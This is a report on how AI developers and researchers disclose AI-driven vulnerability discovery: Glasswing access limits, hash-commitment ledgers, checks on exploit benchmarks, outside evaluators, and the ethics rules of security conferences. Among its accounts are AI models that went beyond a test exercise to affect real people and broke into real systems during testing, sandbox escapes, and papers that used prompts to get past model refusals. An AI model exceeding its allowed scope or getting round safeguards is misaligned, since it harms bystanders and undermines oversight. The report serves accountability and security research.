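Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan. Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos Preview because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

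At first, partners had to keep what they learned inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Anthropic changed the terms in May, and partners may now share findings, tools, practices and code with anyone, including the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. The change followed complaints that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

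The methods then spread quickly. By 22 May, Cisco had released a specification for building a system like its own. By 26 July, as ndurner records, Visa had published an open-source scaffold that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, based on what it had learned in Glasswing. The partners had exclusive use of these methods for only weeks or a few months, until some of them published with Anthropic's permission.

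If Anthropic had wanted to keep the methods secret for longer, it would probably have failed. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document over some period. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With 200, it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how the risk of a leak rises as a programme grows. OpenAI has asked for advice on the same trade-off, since giving more organisations early warning of a flaw lets more of them prepare but also makes a leak more likely.

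Access to a model is easier to restrict than access to a method. Partners use Mythos Preview on servers that the provider controls, so Anthropic can monitor their use and close their accounts. It cannot take back instructions that 200 companies have copied. This control also creates a risk for defenders, who can lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. The US government once used export controls to order the suspension of all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

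Restricting access to a model also helps less once other companies have similar ones. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. If that estimate is right, restricting access gives defenders a head start of at most a year, and how much that helps depends on how many defenders can make use of it.

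The programme looks weakest here. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the 200 partners were one in a thousand. Choosing those whose failure would hurt the most people is a sensible start, and it indirectly protects many others. Quartz reports that large banks passed findings to smaller ones that had no access. But a library like Ana's, maintained by a few volunteers and used by thousands of websites, would have struggled to qualify, while attackers could have studied it without anyone's approval.

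In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI argued for spreading defensive capabilities widely, with safeguards and oversight. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved users work with models on some security tasks that the models would otherwise refuse. SecurityWeek reports that security vendors can build this access into their products, so a small company could benefit through a vendor without applying to the programme.

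OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme for open-source projects, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers check the AI's findings before maintainers see them. More than 30 projects, including Python and curl, had joined at the start. This answers the complaint about fairness better than offering a scaffold for download, because volunteers would still have to find time to run the scaffold and read its reports. It also costs far more per project, and the projects that had joined at the start are a tiny fraction of the software that needs help.

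### Commercial motives and caution

One good reason for developers to publicise what their models can do, even when they hold back the details, is to recruit defenders. Axios reported in February that the head of Anthropic's red team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, wanted to give defenders AI tools for finding vulnerabilities as fast as possible. When Glasswing began, Anthropic promised to share what it learned so that the whole industry could benefit. Maintainers will not search their own code with AI unless they believe it works, and a list of old bugs it has found in famous programs is persuasive evidence.

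The same list also advertises Anthropic's products. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a product for finding flaws, 15 days after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 500 of them. The documentation for the free scaffold begins by recommending Claude Security, the paid version. In May the company reported that customers had used that product to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The patches benefit customers, and Anthropic makes sales.

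Researchers also want credit, which gives them a reason to publish. OpenAI's policy specifies how to name the company when crediting it with discovering a flaw, and allows for credit to individual people or agents. To get credit for a finding, researchers need to publish soon after the patch, while the discovery is news. Credit for a method requires enough detail for other researchers to judge it, which may explain why named research teams at Google and Anthropic have described their workflows more fully than product announcements do.

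Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and these are hard to distinguish from caution. They tend to withhold what they sell. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it loses little by publishing a scaffold, and may gain customers because the scaffold needs a model to run. AISLE and XBOW sell systems built around models that they mostly buy from others, so they keep the systems private and publicise the results. OpenAI sells both models and a security agent, and has published the least about how the agent searches.

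This pattern does not show that the stated safety reasons are false. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mentions the suspicion that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos was at least partly marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to sell widely does attract attention, but Anthropic also gave up revenue by restricting sales and gave early access to Google, a competitor. Both decisions are easier to explain if the company believed the model was dangerous.

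The parts a company withholds can help outsiders judge its motives. If it is worried about misuse, it should be most willing to release the parts that mainly help defenders, such as software that tests whether a patch works, and it should be able to name the conditions under which it would release the rest. Anthropic's public scaffold meets the first standard because it includes patching and leaves out exploits. Its condition for wider access to its strongest models is better safeguards, which is clear in principle, though only Anthropic can judge when it has met that condition. A company that also withholds its patch-checking software is probably protecting its business, which it is entitled to do, but it should not get credit for caution.

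## How can capability claims be checked when details are withheld?

When a developer withholds its prompts, transcripts or exploits, outsiders have to take many of its claims about its model on trust. This makes the claims less effective as warnings, because security teams will only spend money preparing for a new capability if they believe it exists. Publishing a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in a well-known program would convince almost anyone, but attackers could also use it.

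OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is an extreme example of a warning published before the detailed evidence for it. In the post, dated 7 August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before and published it for transparency. More detailed evidence followed on 1 September, two days before the model's release. Until then, a hospital's security team, for example, knew of the possible threat but had little basis for deciding how much to prepare.

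### How a hash commitment works

Suppose Ana has just found the missing width check. She wants to be able to prove later that she knew about it today, without revealing it yet. She can use a hash function such as SHA-3, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one.

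1. Ana writes her report, *m*.
2. She generates a long random number, *r*, and keeps it with the report.
3. She computes the digest *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two together.
4. She publishes *c* where other people can copy it.
5. After the patch is out, she publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute the digest again and compare it with *c*.

The commitment is called "hiding" if nobody can work out the report from *c*, and "binding" if Ana cannot later produce a different report that gives the same *c*.

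Carlini and colleagues, who published 15 commitments in April 2026, attribute both properties to the difficulty of working backwards from a digest. Binding needs a little more than that, because Ana could prepare many versions of two different reports in advance and look for a pair with the same digest. With the 224-bit digests in the April post, this would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or roughly 160 million years on a machine that computed 10¹⁸ digests a second.

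Hiding is easier to get wrong. Suppose Ana leaves out *r* and hashes a single line in a standard format, naming the library, the function and the type of mistake. A stranger could list 1,000 popular libraries with 1,000 functions each and 20 types of mistake, which makes 20 million possible lines. At a million digests a second, trying them all takes 20 seconds. The stranger would learn from the matching line where the flaw is, possibly months before the patch. If Ana includes a random 256-bit *r*, the stranger would have to guess that too, which is infeasible.

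### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic uses the same method on a much larger scale in its disclosure ledger, a public list of commitments to the findings it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each is a 512-bit SHA-3 digest of a structured text file about one finding.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the file includes the project, the location and type of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings, and a separate digest of the proof of concept. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, a reader can download the file, compute its digest and compare the result with the ledger.

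Anthropic's list of fields doesn't include a random value. The entries are probably safe anyway, since an attacker would have to guess several paragraphs of text word for word. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it doesn't yet have the information, so an early entry with little in it would be easier to guess. Adding a random number would be easy and would remove the doubt.

The ledger reveals more about a finding as disclosure proceeds.

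| Stage | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| The maintainer does not have the report yet | Digest and commitment date |
| The maintainer has the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of flaw and the file behind the digest |

The information at the middle stage is of little use to an attacker, because knowing that one of several hundred projects has an unpatched critical flaw hardly narrows the search.

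The dates are less reliable than the digests. When the ledger opened in May, Anthropic said it would let the company prove both a finding's existence and its commitment date. The November version carries a warning that the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the digest was computed or published. Outsiders can therefore be sure only that a digest existed by the time someone outside Anthropic had a copy.

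In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined the ledger after an update in late August. He found that Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice, so a flaw discovered in June could have left no public trace until the end of August. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An entry that Anthropic dated afterwards cannot show whether it found these flaws before the patch, but a digest published on the day of discovery could have.

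### What the digests do not prove

A digest proves only that a file existed. Carlini and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from the digests whether their 15 files are empty. Even if a file is later released and matches its digest, the match doesn't show whether a model found the flaw, how much help it had, or how many attempts failed.

The April commitments covered reports and proofs of concept for flaws in browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to its maintainer. On 17 July 2026, their post still showed all 15 digests and none of the documents. They may still have been within the deadline, which was 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the post. But one of the missing documents concerned a cryptography library flaw that had been public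 since the morning of the post, 101 days earlier.

Some of the withheld flaws may since have been published separately. By November, Anthropic's ledger listed a published flaw in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust. The flaw lets a guest system write outside its own memory on the host, which closely matches the April post's description of a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor. If it is the same flaw, the public now has the substance of the report but still can't check the April digest, because the ledger's digest belongs to a different file. Anthropic would have to publish the original document to make that check possible.

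A company could also cheat with commitments by hashing a thousand guesses and later revealing only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a digest from its ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. In the August data, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones, which led him to question Anthropic's statement at the time that 91.4% of the findings its outside firms had reviewed were real.

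The 245 withdrawn entries are not all false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the file changes its digest. Comparing withdrawals with fixes is also weak evidence, since fixes take months while withdrawing an entry takes minutes. An entry withdrawn before its reveal shows no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a false alarm. Anthropic could solve this by adding a one-word reason to each withdrawn entry.

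Results from individual projects can also provide a check. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg's account of a Mythos search of curl, which reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was real. Five reports about one heavily examined program are too few to contradict a rate based on thousands, but the account came from somebody Anthropic had not hired.

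### How severe are the flaws?

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, but this claim depended on the model's own severity ratings. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware objected that such a large claim rested on only 198 manual reviews.

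The 198 flaws reviewed were probably not a representative sample, since Anthropic sent reviewers the flaws it considered most severe first. A representative sample of that size would be large enough to support a claim about thousands of flaws.

The November data allow a better test. By then, outside firms had rated 1,868 of the findings in the ledger, and their ratings matched Claude's exactly on 88%. Agreement was much weaker on the worst flaws. Claude had rated 302 findings as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 (56%), moving most of the others down to high. Including the few that they moved up, the firms rated 189 findings as critical and 1,222 as high. If the same ratio of 189 to 302 applied to the thousand critical flaws that Anthropic expected in April, about 630 would still be rated critical.

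Maintainers gave lower severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated by August, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic says this is because projects often have their own severity rules, which the model doesn't know. Maintainers also know how people use their software, though some may prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. The firms' ratings therefore support a claim of well over a thousand serious flaws, but the maintainers' ratings suggest the number is lower.

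### Demonstrations on old flaws

A developer can also demonstrate its model on N-days, which are vulnerabilities whose details are already public. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It succeeded on more than half of the 40, or at least 21 of the original 100.

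The post describes two of the exploits step by step. An expert can follow the reasoning and judge whether the exploits work, which is much stronger evidence than a digest. Carlini and colleagues considered this safe because patches for both flaws had been available for over a year. The exploits also needed a special permission that most well-secured machines do not give to ordinary users. Some risk remained because some machines never receive updates, but an attacker had little to gain from these two flaws.

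The model may remember the answers to this kind of test. Researchers often publish exploits for old Linux flaws, and those pages may be in the training data. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published walk-throughs while it worked. Carlini and colleagues argued that its exploits for new flaws were just as sophisticated, so memory could not explain its success. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check it in April because Anthropic was withholding most of the exploits for new flaws.

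A developer that publishes exploits to prove a model's capability has to trade safety against the strength of the proof. Exploits for older flaws are safer to publish, but the model's training data is more likely to have included exploits for the same flaws. Flaws that became public after the model's training ended are a better test, but fewer people will have installed the patches.

### The 181 Firefox exploits

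A score reveals much less than an exploit. The best-known score from April is Mythos Preview's 181 working Firefox exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Maintainers can infer from it that a crash they once treated as harmless may soon be exploitable. Attackers can learn which model would be most useful to them, but nothing about how to write the exploits.

The figure of 181 is also easy to misread, because it counts successful runs rather than different exploits. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the most detailed early criticism, traces it to Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave the model a collection of 50 types of crash that Opus 4.6 had found earlier and ran the test 250 times, and 181 runs (72.4%) succeeded. According to the system card, "almost every successful run relies on the same two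 now-patched bugs". When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

The test program was only part of Firefox and lacked the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote, but readers who saw only the headline number would not have known it, or that two bugs accounted for nearly all the successes.

flyingpenguin concludes that Mythos Preview was hardly better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This goes too far. Sonnet picked out the same two bugs as promising but could not turn them into exploits, and Mythos Preview did so again and again. The test showed a large difference in ability on two bugs and very little about the other 48 types of crash.

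### Broader tests in May 2026

Two academic tests published in May provided broader evidence than the Firefox result. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on both tests and on a third that Anthropic helped develop.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 patched flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome | Full success on 21 | Opus 4.6: none |
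| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source software | 157 | Opus 4.6: 15 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) | $35 million | Next-best model: about $20 million |

ExploitBench gives the model both the flawed program and the patch, so it measures how well a model can turn a patch into an attack, not how well it finds flaws. A program grades the results and changes the layout of the computer's memory between checks, so an exploit that relies on a memorised address fails. Full success means running code of the attacker's choice inside V8, which is like taking control of one browser tab.

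Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the researchers who had built the test then verified all the results and transcripts. This is a sensible compromise because people with the expertise to spot cheating saw the complete record, while the public saw mainly the scores. The check still depends on the developer handing over every run, but inventing a convincing set of transcripts would be much harder than inventing a score.

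ExploitBench also produced some evidence against memorisation. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, had once discussed the same approach privately with another exploit writer, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about it.

The other tests have different weaknesses. ExploitGym's standard version switches off several common protections, so its scores overstate success against a well-defended system. It also allows only two hours per task, which may understate what an attacker with more time could do. SCONE-bench uses only attacks reported after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have succeeded from memory, but the sample is only 12 contracts and a few valuable ones dominate the total. Anthropic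 has published the SCONE-bench software and data, so others can rerun the test with any model they can access.

### How the tests aged by autumn

By September, ExploitBench was no longer hard enough to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% for Astra, about three months after Mythos Preview had fully exploited 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have been exposed to the answers, so it built a new internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

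During this second test, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. It can't have memorised flaws that nobody had published, so this is stronger evidence than the perfect score. But OpenAI was still reporting the flaws to the maintainers and gave no details, and outsiders cannot run the internal test. OpenAI could have published digests of the two reports, as Anthropic did in April, but its post contains none.

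OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, which the post doesn't name. Astra built a complete browser attack that escaped the sandbox when someone opened a web page file. This and the test scores led OpenAI to rate Astra "Critical", its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By publishing the rating, OpenAI warns defenders without identifying a target, but they have to trust its judgement of what counts as "many" and "well-protected".

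Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4%. In May, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17.5%. The gap is probably real, but OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own models, and small differences in time limits or scaffolds could explain some of it.

Anthropic still uses the same tests. In its September system card, it reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test. Repeating a test lets readers compare models over time, but newer models may have been trained on text about the answers. The Firefox flaws, for example, were publicly patched before April.

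In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had further improved at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Most people can't test this claim, because the access restrictions it justifies also keep them from using Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that only approved organisations can use Mythos, while Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards. An independent researcher who gets a poor result from Fable therefore cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it.

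### Were the Mythos claims unverifiable?

In April, critics had good reason to complain. flyingpenguin described how Anthropic's launch announcement, technical post and system card cited one another. The claim of thousands of vulnerabilities appeared in the first two but not in the system card, which had no list of confirmed flaws or count of false alarms. Schneier on Security said it was unclear how much of an advance the new models were, and cited AISLE's replication with cheaper models.

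flyingpenguin also observed that none of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had confirmed a specific finding, and treated their silence as the strongest evidence against the launch. This argument has not aged well. The post appeared six days after the programme began, when the partners still had to keep their findings inside it. Anthropic relaxed that rule in May. Mozilla has since credited Mythos Preview with most of the security fixes it made to Firefox in April, and the November dashboard lists around a hundred CVE entries that anyone can look up.

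A public vulnerability notice can leave unclear which model found the flaw, as a dispute about FreeBSD shows. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD without human help. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that FreeBSD's notice, published 12 days before Mythos Preview launched, credits Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" without saying which Claude model. Three days after that notice, the security firm Calif had Opus 4.6 write two working exploits for the flaw in about four hours.

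Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview to find the flaw. The April post also mentions an outside company's exploit with Opus 4.6 and explains that it needed human guidance, while Mythos Preview's did not. This answers the objection if readers believe Carlini, and they have no particular reason not to. But the notice proves only that the flaw was real. Somebody outside Anthropic would need to see the transcript to check which model found the flaw and how much help it had.

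The ledger did not help with this case at first because it omitted the FreeBSD flaw. Garrity noticed the omission in June and wrote in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that this was the only flaw with a CVE number he had seen Anthropic attribute to Mythos at the launch. Anthropic has since added it to the ledger.

Readers could not verify the most important claims in April, as the critics said, but the critics were wrong to infer that the claims were false. Later evidence supports a large improvement in the ability to write exploits and a large number of real flaws, though it also indicates that the severity ratings were too high.

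### Outsiders who see more than the public

Some evaluators can examine a model or its records without publishing everything they see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before and after release. *Anthropic's Most Capable Model Yet Still Cannot Verify Its Own Output*, by andrewjdevin, cites AISI's finding that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI ran these tests itself, so its result is better evidence than a developer's own score, even though the public cannot repeat the tests.

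AISI also publishes results that are unwelcome to developers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI gave Mythos 5 a challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported this publicly in August. That disclosure makes AISI's favourable findings more believable, though the incident also shows that checking a dangerous capability can do harm. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

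Preparing records for an outsider can itself uncover mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth case. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

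Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

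How much these terms weaken a report depends on what the company removes. Readers lose nothing important if it blacks out the name of an unpatched program, but they lose a great deal if it removes the number of failed attempts, and they may not be able to tell which it has done. Evaluators could help by stating how many passages the company removed, for what kind of reason, and whether any of those passages would have changed the conclusion.

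### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and to describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

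These grounds could cover almost everything that developers now withhold. A company could remove an exploit to protect public safety and a scaffold to protect a trade secret. But it has to give its reason, which would help readers tell caution from commercial secrecy.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on the regulator. Companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. Officials therefore see more than they do in California, though the public may see less.

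Neither set of rules requires a hash commitment, although one would be compatible with both. A developer could publish a hash of the complete report alongside the redacted version. A regulator or court that later obtained the full text could then check that nobody had changed it since.

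## What do academic authors release, and what do conferences require?

Academic authors, like companies, have to weigh letting others check their work against making it easier to misuse. They rarely have a product to protect, and reviewers have some influence over what they release because conferences can reject their papers. The most direct evidence of what they do in practice is *Recognition Without Mitigation*, in which Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, who built the cochise agent, audited 54 papers whose authors had built AI agents for attacking computer systems.

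### The audit of 54 papers

To find the papers, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research, in June 2026 for papers about language models and penetration testing. Of the 215 results, 35 met their criteria. Many researchers in this field publish only preprints, which are posted online without peer review, so Happe and Cito also looked through 186 papers that cited two early works and added 19 of them. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that carries out attacks under the control of a language model, and report results from running it.

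They then coded each paper on 11 points, including whether it had an ethics section, whom it expected to benefit, how it kept the experiment safe and whether the code was public. They also recorded whether it acknowledged dual use, meaning that attackers as well as defenders could use the work. Happe coded all the papers and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two language models coded the same papers from the same instructions. Both researchers reviewed every disagreement, but they do not report how many there were. Five of the papers were their own, and they marked these in the results. Another team would probably get somewhat different percentages, because many of the codes depend on judgement.

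Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of measure: restricting access to the agent, reporting a vulnerability or a way around a model's safeguards to whoever could fix it, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Four of the eight papers qualified only because their authors withheld the agent or restricted access to it. If that is not counted as a measure, the share falls to 7%.

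The 15% is a strict count. Happe and Cito also made the most generous count they could justify, which included general advice such as hardening systems and treated every unreleased agent as deliberately withheld. On that count, 38 papers (70%) had some measure against misuse.

Authors took much more care over the experiments themselves. They described at least one precaution in 49 papers (91%), such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These precautions protect bystanders during the research, but anyone who downloads the agent can remove them.

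### What the authors released

Half of the papers gave readers either the code or the prompts.

| What the authors did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the source code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed offensive prompts but released no code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code for security reasons, or restricted access | 4 | 7% |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

The 23 silent papers can't be counted as cautious. Their authors may have worried about misuse, but they may also have had untidy code, a second paper to write or an employer who objected. Some may have put the code online without mentioning it. Of the 27 papers that released nothing, 12 discuss dual use, compared with 19 of the 27 that released code or prompts. If caution explained most of the silence, the first group should have discussed it more often. With groups this small the difference could be due to chance, but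 it doesn't support that explanation.

Only nine papers (17%) discussed what would happen to their agent as models improved. Most of them treated it as good news, and only two acknowledged that a better model would also make the agent easier to abuse. This omission is serious because users can put a new model into an old scaffold, as the cochise results show.

Nine papers also used prompts that got around a model's refusal to help with attacks, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. There is usually nobody to notify about a method, but a provider can respond to these prompts by changing the model or its filters, much as a maintainer patches a library. Authors could therefore report such a prompt privately and wait before publishing it. Happe and Cito recommend that researchers make this standard practice.

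Happe and Cito's audit covers penetration-testing agents and excludes benchmarks, evaluations of what models can do, and systems that only generate exploits. Most of the agents applied known attacks to practice machines, and only one of the 54 papers reported new vulnerabilities. The results therefore apply to vulnerability discovery only by analogy. Researchers who look for new flaws have to deal with maintainers, which may make them more careful about disclosure. They can also argue more easily that defenders need their tools, which may make them more willing to release code. We can't tell from the audit which effect is stronger.

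### The ethics rules for 2026

Most of these papers came out before the main security conferences tightened their rules. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They report that USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025 and rejected over 20% of first-round papers, mainly for omitting the section. The four conferences still had different rules in 2026.

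| Conference in 2026 | Ethics statement | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required for every paper | Required, unless the authors justify an exception |
| IEEE S&P | Required, but may consist of the word "None" | Strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Required if the work raises ethical concerns | Required, unless the authors justify an exception |
| NDSS | Optional | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

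USENIX had the most detailed requirements. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain why they had decided to publish. The guidelines include faster vulnerability finding as an example of work that could help both defenders and adversaries. Under the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

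The other three left more for authors to decide. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* referred authors to the USENIX guidelines for details. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* focused on findings and required authors to report any vulnerability to those affected before the deadline for replying to reviewers. NDSS made the ethics section optional but still expected authors to anticipate the harm that publishing could do. Happe and Cito also looked at two smaller conferences, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, which gave authors only a sentence or two of guidance. All six could reject a paper on ethical grounds.

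### Why the rules may change little

Happe and Cito expect that most authors will satisfy these rules without doing anything to prevent misuse. An author can list the people affected, admit that criminals might use the agent, and release it the same day. The more demanding rules often don't apply. A university ethics board normally reviews experiments that involve people, so testing an agent on practice machines in a closed laboratory doesn't need its approval. The duty to report vulnerabilities doesn't cover a paper that only uses known attacks. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask authors directly about the terms of release and help for defenders.

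This is a prediction, and USENIX's demand for mitigations goes further than they imply. But USENIX also let authors list harms they had not reduced, so an author could comply by honestly writing that nothing prevents misuse. Interviews by Hantke and colleagues provide some independent support. Several interviewees feared that too much regulation would lead authors to treat ethics as a formality, for example by having a language model write the section. These are opinions from a small group, though it included people who had run conferences and their ethics committees.

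The duty to report applies to a paper about finding vulnerabilities, so authors would have to contact maintainers about every flaw their system found. They could still publish the scaffold that found the flaws, because none of the reporting rules covers a method.

Conferences differ in how they have changed their rules for 2027. USENIX has made its ethics appendix voluntary, though it strongly encourages authors to include one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for work with new or substantial risks. IEEE S&P now asks authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, to discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. This request fits discovery systems well. NDSS has kept its wording. In its 2027 *Call for Papers*, AsiaCCS asks for an ethics appendix only if the work may raise concerns, but it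 requires an open science appendix for every paper.

A researcher could therefore face quite different questions about the same paper depending on the conference. The USENIX rule lasted for two editions, hardly long enough to learn whether it changed what authors released.

### Conferences also push authors to publish their code

In their ethics rules, conferences ask authors to think about misuse, but their open science rules encourage authors to release everything. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share code, data and scripts, and the conference can reject even a provisionally accepted paper if its authors refuse. Authors may ask for an exception. According to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, if the reviewers find the reason insufficient, the authors must share the material or lose the publication.

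The exceptions to these sharing requirements suit specific findings better than general methods. In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX allowed authors to withhold material to keep others from using an attack method "before defenses are deployed". Authors can publish an exploit once maintainers have patched the flaw, but a general method for finding flaws has no equivalent patch. USENIX also listed zero-day exploits as something authors might be unable to share, but still expected them to publish the rest, including source code. An author could therefore easily withhold an exploit but would have to justify withholding the scaffold that produced it.

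Under these rules, authors needed a reason to withhold code but not to release it. A young researcher who needs the publication would have to be quite sure the code was dangerous before withholding it and risking a rejection. A released scaffold is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged it safe. The open science rules still serve a purpose, since without them authors could cite security whenever their code was embarrassing.

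In 2026, USENIX accepted papers only if everything the authors had supplied for review remained publicly available, so authors had no obvious way to show reviewers a scaffold without also releasing it to the public. For 2027, USENIX invites authors to submit such material confidentially and state which parts will stay private. ACM CCS already restricted access to the assigned reviewers in 2026, and it encouraged authors who could not share everything to provide partial or redacted versions. With confidential access, reviewers can at least run the code, although they have limited time and other scientists still cannot build on it.

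Conference rules don't help if the method is public before the reviewers see it. USENIX and IEEE S&P both let authors post a preprint during review, so a committee could decide that a scaffold is too dangerous to publish months after it became available to download. Authors who never submit their work to a conference don't face these rules. In the audit, 13 of the 19 papers not indexed in Scopus released code or prompts, compared with 14 of the 35 that were indexed. This difference, too, could be due to chance, but it suggests that conferences review only part of what reaches attackers.

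### The case for release

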